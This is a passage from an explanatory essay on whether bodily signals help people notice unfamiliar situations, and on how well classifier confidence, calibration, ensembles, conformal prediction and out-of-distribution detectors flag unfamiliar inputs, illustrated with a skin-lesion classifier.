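Rolls defends a rival theory, in which emotions are states that rewards and punishments produce, and the orbitofrontal cortex works out the value of both before the body reacts. He argues that bodily reactions are too coarse, because measurements of heart rate, breathing, sweating and hormones can roughly separate anger from fear but not the many finer emotions that people feel. He also argues that the brain would gain nothing from using these reactions, because it has to evaluate a situation before it can trigger one. Sending the result out to the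 body and measuring it again would be inefficient and add noise.

Bodily signals are coarse, which is a good reason to doubt that they guide people through strange situations in any detail, but a coarse signal can still interrupt what someone is doing. According to Rolls, Damasio suggested in a talk in 2000 that somatic markers might reflect only an emotion's intensity and provide a jolt to spur the system on. That would make them much like Simon's interrupts, which do not have to come from a body.

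The argument about inefficiency is less convincing because evolution has produced many inefficient arrangements. A detour can also be useful if it provides an independent check, as Johnson's safety interlocks do, but a reaction that the brain sets off is not very independent.

### What arousal does to judgement

Even so, bodily signals affect how sure people are and how familiar things seem. In an experiment that Micah Allen and colleagues published in 2016, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence. Just before some of the clouds appeared, the researchers flashed a disgusted face too briefly for participants to notice. The flashes increased participants' arousal, which showed in their pupils and heart rates. Noisier movement normally makes people less confident, but this effect was weaker after an unseen face.

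Chris Fiacconi and colleagues reported in the same year that recognition can depend on the heartbeat. Sensors in the arteries send the brain a burst of signals each time the heart pumps. People's judgments about whether they had seen a face before depended partly on whether the face appeared during this burst or between bursts.

Rolls describes further evidence of this kind, although he gives it less weight. An injection of adrenaline can make an emotion stronger, but the situation determines which emotion it is. In one experiment, an actor insulted people's parents to make them angry or played with a hula hoop to make them happy. Patients with more damage to the somatosensory cortex, which registers signals from the body, report a greater loss of emotion. Rolls suspects that this damage may disrupt the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex.

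All of this would be hard to explain if the body only reflected judgements the brain had already made. But a bodily signal may influence a judgement without improving it. Suppose a woman looks at 100 faces she has seen before and 100 new ones. Between heartbeats, she calls 70 of the old faces and 20 of the new ones familiar. When her heart pumps, she calls 75 of the old faces and 25 of the new ones familiar. Her heartbeat has changed her answers without making her better at telling old faces from new.

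In Allen's experiment, the arousal may have made people's confidence less reliable, since they should be less confident when the dots are harder to read. A bodily signal can also make an ordinary situation seem strange. Rolls says that someone who felt her heart pounding for no reason might wonder what was happening.

### What breathlessness misses

Breathlessness seems to be a better alarm than a racing heart, because it can warn a person of a danger she has not seen, heard or smelled. Solms relies on breathlessness in his example of the burning building. But the feeling depends mainly on carbon dioxide rather than on oxygen, which the brain needs most urgently.

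Carbon dioxide is usually a reliable sign of low oxygen, because someone who can't breathe accumulates it as she runs out of oxygen. In unusual situations, though, oxygen can run low before carbon dioxide builds up. A worker who climbs into a tank full of nitrogen still breathes out carbon dioxide, so he can lose consciousness without feeling short of air. Swimmers who breathe hard before a dive get rid of carbon dioxide without storing much extra oxygen. This delays the urge to breathe, and some black out under water before they feel it.

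The body's oxygen sensors don't detect carbon monoxide poisoning. The gas takes the place of oxygen on haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. But the sensors in the neck that can make a person breathe harder respond to oxygen dissolved in the blood, and that amount hardly changes. A family with a faulty boiler may get headaches and feel sick or dizzy, but these bodily signals are easy to mistake for flu. A cheap household detector doesn't need oxygen and isn't at risk from the gas, yet it measures the gas directly and sounds an alarm.

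Like the program that flagged skin spots by their size, the body's alarm works only if an unfamiliar danger changes the quantity it measures. An office fire changes that quantity, but there is less reason to trust the alarm the more a situation differs from those in which it evolved. The alarm can also go off when there is no danger, as when someone having a panic attack feels that she is suffocating in a room with plenty of air.

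### Influence and necessity

Researchers can show that a bodily signal influences what people notice by changing the signal and finding that judgements change with it. Allen's and Fiacconi's experiments come close to this. Showing that people need the signal would require removing it and finding that they stop noticing. The studies closest to this test suggest that the signal isn't required. Patients with ventromedial damage recognised faces without the usual sweating, and patients with autonomic failure learned which card decks to avoid.

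But recognising a known face or learning to avoid a losing deck is different from spotting a skin condition that is missing from the textbooks, and Rolls lists no test like that for the patients with autonomic failure. The speed of the eye movements is more direct evidence about noticing. The eyes move too soon for the heart or sweat glands to have caused the brain's first response to something new, but bodily signals could still have a later effect. A doctor who notices something odd about a spot might dismiss it if her body stayed calm, and none of these experiments tested for that.

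No patient has lost every bodily signal, and nobody could survive without a body that supplies the brain with blood and oxygen. People therefore need a regulated body to notice the unfamiliar, but only in the sense that they need one for any mental task, such as arithmetic. Children may also need bodily signals to learn what matters, and may keep the ability to notice the unfamiliar as adults even if they lose many of those signals. The patients with autonomic failure can't settle this, because they grew up with working nerves.

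## What calibrated confidence can and cannot show

Even if people can notice the unfamiliar without signals from the heart or gut, that doesn't mean machines have anything to use instead. The obvious candidate is the confidence score that most classifiers already compute for each answer. Engineers have become good at making these scores match accuracy on familiar cases, but the match can fail on unfamiliar ones, and the usual way of measuring it can miss the failure.

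### From scores to probabilities

Softmax is the function that rescales a classifier's raw scores, which can be positive or negative, into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for diagnosis $k$ and there are $K$ diagnoses, the probability of diagnosis $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three diagnoses scores a skin spot 4 for mole, 2 for melanoma and 1 for wart. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their total, 64.7, gives 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier outputs "mole" with 84% confidence.

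The formula doesn't ensure that 84% of such answers are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were often overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories was more accurate than an older five-layer network, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by much more. They traced this overconfidence to late training, when a network already gets almost all its training pictures right. The network can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident about those pictures, but its accuracy on new ones doesn't keep up.

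To measure the problem, they sorted a network's answers into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 answers at 70% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 percentage points in the first bin and equals it in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

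Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing every score by the same number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax. With $T = 2$, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, so no diagnosis changes. Engineers choose the temperature that works best on labelled cases the network did not train on. For the 110-layer network, doing this reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

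That is a large improvement from adjusting one number, but Guo and colleagues assumed that the cases used to set the temperature came from the same distribution as the cases the network would see later. The temperature is also the same for every picture, so a familiar mole and an eleventh skin condition get the same correction.

Confidence is useful when new cases resemble the training data. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on images of skin lesions. The methods largely agreed on which images were difficult, and handing over the most uncertain cases removed a disproportionate share of the errors. However, the study tested only images like those in training.

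### A perfectly calibrated classifier that gives no warning

Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 cases and reports 90% confidence on every one. Of these, 980 show familiar conditions, and the classifier gets 900 of them right. The other 20 show an eleventh condition, so it gets all of them wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the calibration error is zero, even though the classifier is as confident on the unfamiliar cases as on the familiar ones.

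This is possible because two errors cancel. At 90% confidence, the classifier should correctly classify 882 of the 980 familiar patients and 18 of the 20 unfamiliar ones. It actually classifies 900 familiar patients correctly and no unfamiliar ones, so its overall accuracy is still 90%.

Neither recalibration nor a confidence threshold can help, because the calibration error is already zero and every patient gets the same figure.

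Calibration is an average over a population of cases, so a calibration figure means little without a description of that population. If the eleventh condition spread until 200 of every 1,000 patients had it, the classifier would be right about 735 times but would still report 90% confidence. The calibration test would have been accurate for the patients in it, but they would no longer be representative of the clinic's patients.

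A confidence figure can be perfectly calibrated without depending on the case, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* If 10% of the spots at a clinic are melanomas, a program can be perfectly calibrated for that clinic by giving every spot a 10% chance of melanoma without looking at any photographs.

One remedy is to require calibration within subgroups as well as overall, which *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) discusses as multicalibration. A clinic might check calibration separately for each age group, skin tone and type of camera. Such checks can reveal large differences. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), a model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points in one demographic group and by 11.6 points in another.

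But an auditor can only check groups that are in the data. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes methods that check a list of groups chosen in advance, and a newer test that needs no list but covers only subgroups that appear in the audit data. If the clinic has no confirmed cases of the eleventh condition, neither approach can test how the classifier handles it.

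*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a second program can predict a classifier's losses better than the classifier's own probabilities do, the classifier must be miscalibrated on some subgroup that a program can identify. The reverse also holds. In the clinic, a program that could pick out the 20 unfamiliar patients would predict the errors much better than a constant 90% does. So engineers may be able to build a better alarm even when calibration looks perfect, but they would usually need confirmed mistakes to train it on.

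### Why some networks grow more confident far from their training data

In the clinic example, the classifier is as confident about unfamiliar cases as about familiar ones. Some networks become even more confident as the input moves away from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

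These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into regions, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input. If someone multiplies all the values in an input by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score rises or falls at a constant rate. Unless two scores change at exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing, and softmax converts this into confidence that approaches 100%.

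With two diagnoses and a gap equal to the factor $\alpha$, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}$$

This gives a confidence of 73% at a factor of 1, 95% at 3 and 99.995% at 10. Temperature scaling does not solve the problem. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, which lowers the confidence at a factor of 10 to 99.3%, but confidence is back to 99.995% at a factor of 20.

This overconfidence comes from the network's design, so other designs can avoid it. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the probabilities become nearly equal, so a classifier with ten diagnoses would give each about 10%. They also added noise images to the training data of ReLU image classifiers and penalised confident answers to them. This lowered confidence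 on noise and on several unrelated sets of images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score provably outgrows the others far from the training data.

Newer kinds of models can behave differently. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses models that make predictions from tables of data, and finds that very distant inputs should all tend toward the same prediction, so the confidence would also be the same however strange the input was. The proof uses a simplified one-layer model and applies only in an extreme limit, so it describes a tendency.

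The theorem about ReLU networks has a limitation too. As Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum and an image therefore can't be infinitely far from the training data. The eleventh skin condition is probably close to that data, and may look so much like a mole that even a radial basis function network would classify it as one with high confidence.

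### Calibration when the data change

Less extreme changes also affect calibration. Ideally, a network's confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues checked whether it does by training networks on clean data and testing them on increasingly altered data. The image tests included 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths.

With every method tested, calibration got worse as the distortion increased. On one set of small photographs, the median calibration error across the distortions was 12.7% with plain softmax, 4.9% with temperature scaling and 3.7% with ten networks combined. For the worst quarter of the distortions, the errors were at least 28.8%, 18.0% and 11.0% respectively. But on data about clicks on online advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median error from 9.7% to 11.3%.

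In a test resembling the eleventh diagnosis, the same team trained networks to sort DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes. The networks were right about 80% of the time on the known classes. On the mix, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence. That figure depends on how many unknown sequences were in the mix, but requiring high confidence did not filter them out.

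These networks are old, and later image classifiers fail differently. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer designs with three established ones and found that the newer designs were underconfident on familiar photographs. One newer design, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older model was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 3.8%. When the researchers distorted the photographs, the newer models became less accurate but better calibrated.

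The newer models' calibration can improve on distorted images without the models recognising the distortion. Suppose a model is right on 88% of clean photographs with an average confidence of 80%, and on 72% of blurred ones with an average confidence of 70%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 8 points to 2, although the model makes more than twice as many mistakes. Hekler and colleagues give a similar explanation for the improvement, that distortion tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the original underconfidence.

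Correcting the underconfidence on clean photographs removes this safety margin. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar images from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it increased the error of EVA, another newer model, by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points at the two strongest levels of distortion. The benefits of newer designs also did not carry over well to biomedical images. On four sets of these images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new.

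In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested 420 models on changes that happen in practice, such as new scanners, different tissue-staining methods and photographs from other places. Models first trained on very large image collections were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Combining three models improved calibration further.

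For single models, the researchers also added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data they used to choose the temperature. This improved calibration on the changed data but often worsened it on familiar data. This is probably because the textures push the temperature up, which lowers confidence on everything without helping to identify which cases deserve caution.

Current models are still overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images. With heavy simulated cloud, one model had a calibration error of 40.0% before temperature scaling, a correction fitted to clean images, and 40.3% after it. Ensembles helped somewhat. Replacing the model's last stage with a Gaussian process, a method that becomes less certain away from its training examples, roughly halved its overconfidence at similar accuracy. So engineers can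 reduce overconfidence by changing how a model computes its confidence, but they can't rely on a correction fitted to clean images.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty matters most for an alarm, but a single confidence figure mixes it with aleatoric uncertainty. Bayesian methods are meant to separate the two by estimating how much the answer would vary among networks that all fit the training data.

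A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each of its internal numbers, or weights, instead of one fixed value. Calculating these ranges exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers approximate them, for example by running the same picture through a network many times and switching off different random parts each time. A simpler alternative is a deep ensemble, in which engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points, average their probabilities and treat their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

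They can measure this in bits. Entropy is the surprise a system should expect on average, given its own probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

An even split between two diagnoses has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard way to divide up the uncertainty of an ensemble with $M$ members:

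$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction. Imagine three ensembles, each with two members, that have to choose between melanoma and mole:

| Melanoma probability from each member | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
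|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 3% and 3% | 3% | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |

The top two ensembles report the same 50% chance of melanoma. In the first, both members rate the picture as ambiguous, so a biopsy would help. In the second, one member gives a probability near 100% and the other near 0%, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. An alarm based on disagreement between members would go off only for the second.

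In the third ensemble, both members are 97% sure that the spot is a mole. If the patient has the eleventh condition, both are wrong, and their disagreement is still zero. This can easily happen because members usually have the same design and learn from the same photographs, so they may all have learned that a small, round, brown spot is a mole.

An ensemble also doesn't check whether a new picture resembles the training pictures. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to it differently. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a case where the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing under covariate shift even as their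 errors grew.

More data and larger ensembles can make disagreement less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), epistemic uncertainty becomes a weaker signal of unfamiliarity as a model learns from more familiar inputs. Another million photographs of the ten known conditions would reduce disagreement among the ensemble's members, but the eleventh condition would be just as new. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) compared ten groups of networks and varied the number of networks in each group from 1 to 64. As the groups grew, their average predictions became more alike, even far from the training data, and disagreement between groups became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The paper suggests that a single large network may partly behave like one of these groups.

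The amount of disagreement among members does not reliably show what kind of uncertainty they have. Two members that have learned nothing about a case might both answer 50/50, and the formula would then count all their uncertainty as aleatoric. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof that disagreement measured this way is not highest under complete ignorance. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what engineers count as the model. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that if they treat the averaged prediction as a single model, the total stays the same but all of it counts as aleatoric.

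In practice the two estimates often rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between them in a pretrained network, compared with 0.312 in one trained from scratch. Yet pretraining improved calibration in the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, so a clinic could have a well-calibrated network whose estimates are almost no help in deciding whether to order a biopsy or collect more training data.

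Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current methods leave out part of epistemic uncertainty. If every model in an ensemble makes the same systematic error, the methods don't count it as a lack of knowledge and overestimate aleatoric uncertainty instead. Ordinary calibration tests don't catch this because they check the probabilities, not how the uncertainty is divided between epistemic and aleatoric. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a separate test of whether reported epistemic uncertainty matches how far predictions spread around the truth. Methods with similar accuracy differed substantially on this test.

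### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the classifier's own probabilities are inaccurate.

Suppose a clinic has 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses. For each patient, a program calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. If the classifier gave it 70%, the score is 0.3, and higher scores mean worse predictions. The program uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If that is 0.8, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with 55% for melanoma, 40% for mole and 5% for wart would get the set {melanoma, mole}.

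The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient is like the other 99, her score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains her diagnosis. A bad classifier will produce larger sets, but they will still contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

"Like the other 99" means, precisely, that the cases are exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same when someone reorders the cases. If the clinic shuffled the 100 files, the scores would give no hint of which patient came last. An unfamiliar situation usually breaks exchangeability. For example, the files would no longer be exchangeable if the eleventh condition reached the clinic only after the program had set its threshold.

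Unfamiliar cases can cause trouble even without breaking the condition. Suppose 2% of the clinic's patients have always had the eleventh condition, including among the 99. The guarantee holds, but only on average, and a set can contain only diagnoses on the list. In 1,000 cases, the sets could include the right answer for 900 of the 980 familiar patients and for none of the 20 unfamiliar ones, which is exactly 90%. (A set can also be empty, if no diagnosis reaches the threshold. An empty set would be a useful warning, but a classifier that is 97% sure of a mole won't produce one.)

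Researchers have extended conformal prediction to data that change in particular ways. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a method for covariate shift that gives each confirmed case a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

If smartphone photographs made up 10% of the confirmed cases but now make up 50% of new ones, each confirmed smartphone case gets a weight of 5, and each of the others gets about 0.56. The guarantee then holds again, provided that the weights are right and the relationship between photographs and their correct labels hasn't changed. But if a kind of photograph never appeared among the confirmed cases, $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero for it, and weighting can't correct for its absence.

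Other extensions replace exchangeability with different assumptions. Some of the methods listed in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) allow diagnoses to become more or less common, as long as cases of each diagnosis still look the same. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses new, undiagnosed cases and substitutes the classifier's own guesses for the missing diagnoses. Its method can guarantee a minimum rate of correct sets if the way each diagnosis looks changes only by a limited amount. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered some of the lost reliability by producing larger sets.

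The guarantee can fail badly when the change has no known limit. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a case study, with a target of 90% of sets containing the right answer. Depending on the task, the actual share was between 83.6% and 99.9% on validation data and between 12% and 100% on later data. In every task, two statistical tests detected that the data had changed, but they could not distinguish the tasks where the sets failed from those where they still worked.

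Adaptive conformal inference instead uses feedback, making the sets larger after misses and smaller after successes. In the COVID-19 study, it brought the average back to the target, but the sets became much less informative. In a skin clinic, the sets would change only after biopsy results came back. If the eleventh condition kept spreading, the sets would grow for every patient, including those with ordinary moles, and even a set of all ten diagnoses would not include the eleventh condition.

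## What out-of-distribution detection can and cannot show

A confidence score measures a classifier's certainty about its choice among the diagnoses it was trained to recognize. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether the picture belongs with the training data in the first place. Most detectors compute one number for each input and flag the input when that number crosses a threshold. Detectors measure different things, so they miss different kinds of unfamiliar input.

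### Four scores

The simplest detector flags a picture as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest softmax probability is low. It will flag an ordinary spot that could be either a mole or a melanoma, and miss an eleventh condition that the classifier wasn't trained on but labels a mole with 97% confidence.

Softmax ignores the overall level of the raw scores, and the energy score puts it back. If $z_k$ is the raw score for diagnosis $k$, the energy is

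$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The earlier spot, with scores of 4, 2 and 1 for mole, melanoma and wart, has an energy of −4.17. A picture with scores of 1, −1 and −2 would have the same softmax probabilities, including 84% for mole, but a higher energy of −1.17. A picture counts as unfamiliar under this measure when it matches none of the diagnoses strongly. If a picture of the eleventh condition strongly matches "mole", its energy will be as low as a mole's.

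The third score looks at an earlier stage of the calculation. Before a network scores the diagnoses, it turns the picture into a long list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis method finds the average features for each diagnosis and measures how far the new picture is from the nearest average:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the picture's features and $\mu_c$ for the average features of diagnosis $c$. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose the only features are size and darkness, which have a correlation of 0.8 in moles, so larger moles tend to be darker. A spot that is two standard deviations larger and two standard deviations darker than the average mole has a distance of 4.4. A spot that is two standard deviations larger but two paler has a distance of 40,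 because moles almost never combine those properties. The method can catch cases that a check on size alone would miss. But it can only use features the network has learned to compute, and a network that learned to separate ten conditions may have no feature that distinguishes the eleventh.

This idea has many variations. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) records the lowest and highest value that each of a network's internal measurements takes within a group of similar training pictures. One version of the score counts how many of a new picture's measurements fall outside those limits.

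The fourth score comes from a generative model, which learns what the training pictures look like without using their labels. The model assigns every possible picture a probability density, and the detector treats a low density as a sign of unfamiliarity. This method has failed in a surprising way, though it seems the most direct of the four.

### Benchmark results

Researchers usually report two measures. One is AUROC, the score used in *MARVEL*, which shows how reliably a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs as stranger than familiar ones (guessing gives 50%). For the other measure, FPR95, they set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, then count how many familiar inputs also set off the alarm. (Some papers do the reverse. They let 95% of the familiar inputs pass and count the unfamiliar ones that pass with them.)

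As in *MARVEL*, detection is usually worse when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) explains that the OpenOOD benchmark divides its test sets into "near" ones, which are closer to the training classes in meaning or appearance, and "far" ones. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) gives typical examples: for a network that has learned ten kinds of animals and vehicles, photographs of other objects would be near, and handwritten digits would be far.

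Yahiaoui and colleagues give the following averages for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the figures for older methods from the benchmark's leaderboard and the papers that introduced those methods. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activity before computing the energy, did best in their comparison.

| Score | AUROC, near | False alarms at 95% detection, near | AUROC, far | False alarms at 95% detection, far |
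|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 76.0% | 65.7% | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 68.6% | 89.5% | 38.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 59.8% | 96.5% | 16.5% |

SCALE performs well on the far sets, but on the near sets even SCALE would have to flag about 60% of ordinary photographs to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

Detectors that use vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, do somewhat better. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes one that compares each picture with names of things outside the 1,000 classes. It had an AUROC of 84.2% on one of the near sets, compared with 80.0% for the highest softmax probability in Yahiaoui and colleagues' table. But these models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, which probably included many of the "unfamiliar" objects.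 The test may show that they can tell when an object is not on a list, which is easier than detecting a kind of object that was not in their training data.

The best score for one kind of image can be among the worst for another. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 22 existing detectors on everyday photographs, medical images and images from industrial inspection. Mahalanobis distance, the weakest score in the table above, had an average AUROC of 83.5% on the medical images and 95.3% on the industrial ones. Energy averaged 55.1% on the medical images. On an industrial task involving wheat, its AUROC was 26.1%, so it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

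Even on ImageNet, energy averaged only 41.7% in these tests, although Krumpl and colleagues used the same network design as Yahiaoui and colleagues. The "extreme" test sets they added can't explain the difference, because energy would still have averaged 55% if it had scored zero on those sets and matched the table on the others. The two networks may have been trained differently. Whatever the cause, an engineer can't assume that a detector chosen from a leaderboard will work as well on her own network.

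Tuning a detector on examples of unfamiliar images doesn't reliably solve this. One method computes Mahalanobis distances at several stages, or layers, of a network and uses such examples to decide how much weight to give each layer. It got 98.4% on the medical images and 54.4% on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues found that the best weights depended on which unfamiliar images they used for tuning. Early layers, which respond to simple patterns, worked best for some medical images, and later layers for everyday photographs.

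PRISM merges features from early and late layers and learns only from familiar images. It averaged 93.9% over all three areas, compared with 89.1% for the next best detector. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the people who invented the method. They also report that some detectors did worse on the extreme images, so more unusual inputs aren't always easier to detect.

### Why likelihood misleads

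Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new photographs of the same kind and on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, which averaged 2.39 bits per dimension (lower means more likely), compared with 3.46 for the new animals and vehicles. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density roughly $2^{3300}$ times as high as that of a typical animal or vehicle.

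Two other types of generative model made the same error. It did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on images of house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to images of animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

Part of the explanation is that pictures of house numbers vary less than the familiar ones. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in both kinds of picture, but its standard deviation is 10 in the familiar pictures and 1 in the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar values then all lie near 0, where the density of the familiar values is highest.

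With thousands of measurements, the point of highest density can be far from almost all the data. If a picture consisted of 3,072 independent, normally distributed measurements, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, density would be highest where every measurement is 0. Yet almost every actual picture would be about 55 units from that point, because many small deviations add up. A detector based on density would give its best rating to the all-zero picture, which is unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers therefore use a typicality test, which flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

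Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that both approaches can fail even if the model has learned the density perfectly, because density depends on how someone chose to record the data.

Suppose a measurement $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. The values 0.1 and 0.9 are then equally likely. Now suppose a different instrument records $y = x^2$ instead. No information is lost, since anyone can recover $x$ by taking the square root. But squaring squeezes the small values together and spreads the large ones apart, and the density changes accordingly:

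$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dy}{dx}\right|^{-1} = \frac{1}{2x}$$

At $x = 0.1$ the density is now 5, and at $x = 0.9$ it is 0.56. A detector that flags the 5% of cases with the lowest density would flag every $x$ above 0.95. If the instrument recorded the square root of $x$ instead, the same detector would flag every $x$ below 0.05. (Digital cameras do something like this when they store brightness, because they usually record roughly a power of it.)

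Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable re-encoding of the data can make the density the same everywhere or even reverse the density ranking of any two points. Their most damaging re-encodings are too contrived for an engineer to choose by accident. But they show that low density can't be what makes a case unfamiliar, since changing the file format of a patient's record doesn't make the patient more unusual. When low density does help detect unfamiliar cases, it's because someone has chosen an encoding in which those cases happen to have low density.

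### Answering the wrong question

A ratio of two densities does not have this problem. Suppose that unfamiliar values of $x$ have a density of $2x$. At $x = 0.9$, the unfamiliar density is 1.8 and the familiar density is 1, so the ratio is 1.8. After squaring $x$, the densities are 1 and 0.56, and the ratio is still 1.8. However, using this ratio requires an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

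Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on how common it is among unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar ones. A model of the familiar inputs can estimate only how common it is among the familiar ones.

They give an example in which a worse model makes a better detector. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar values rates −2 and 2 as equally strange, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 86%. A model that wrongly puts the familiar values far to the left of 0 rates values as stranger the further right they are, which raises the AUROC to about 92%. But nobody could tell that this error would help without knowing which side the unfamiliar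 values were on.

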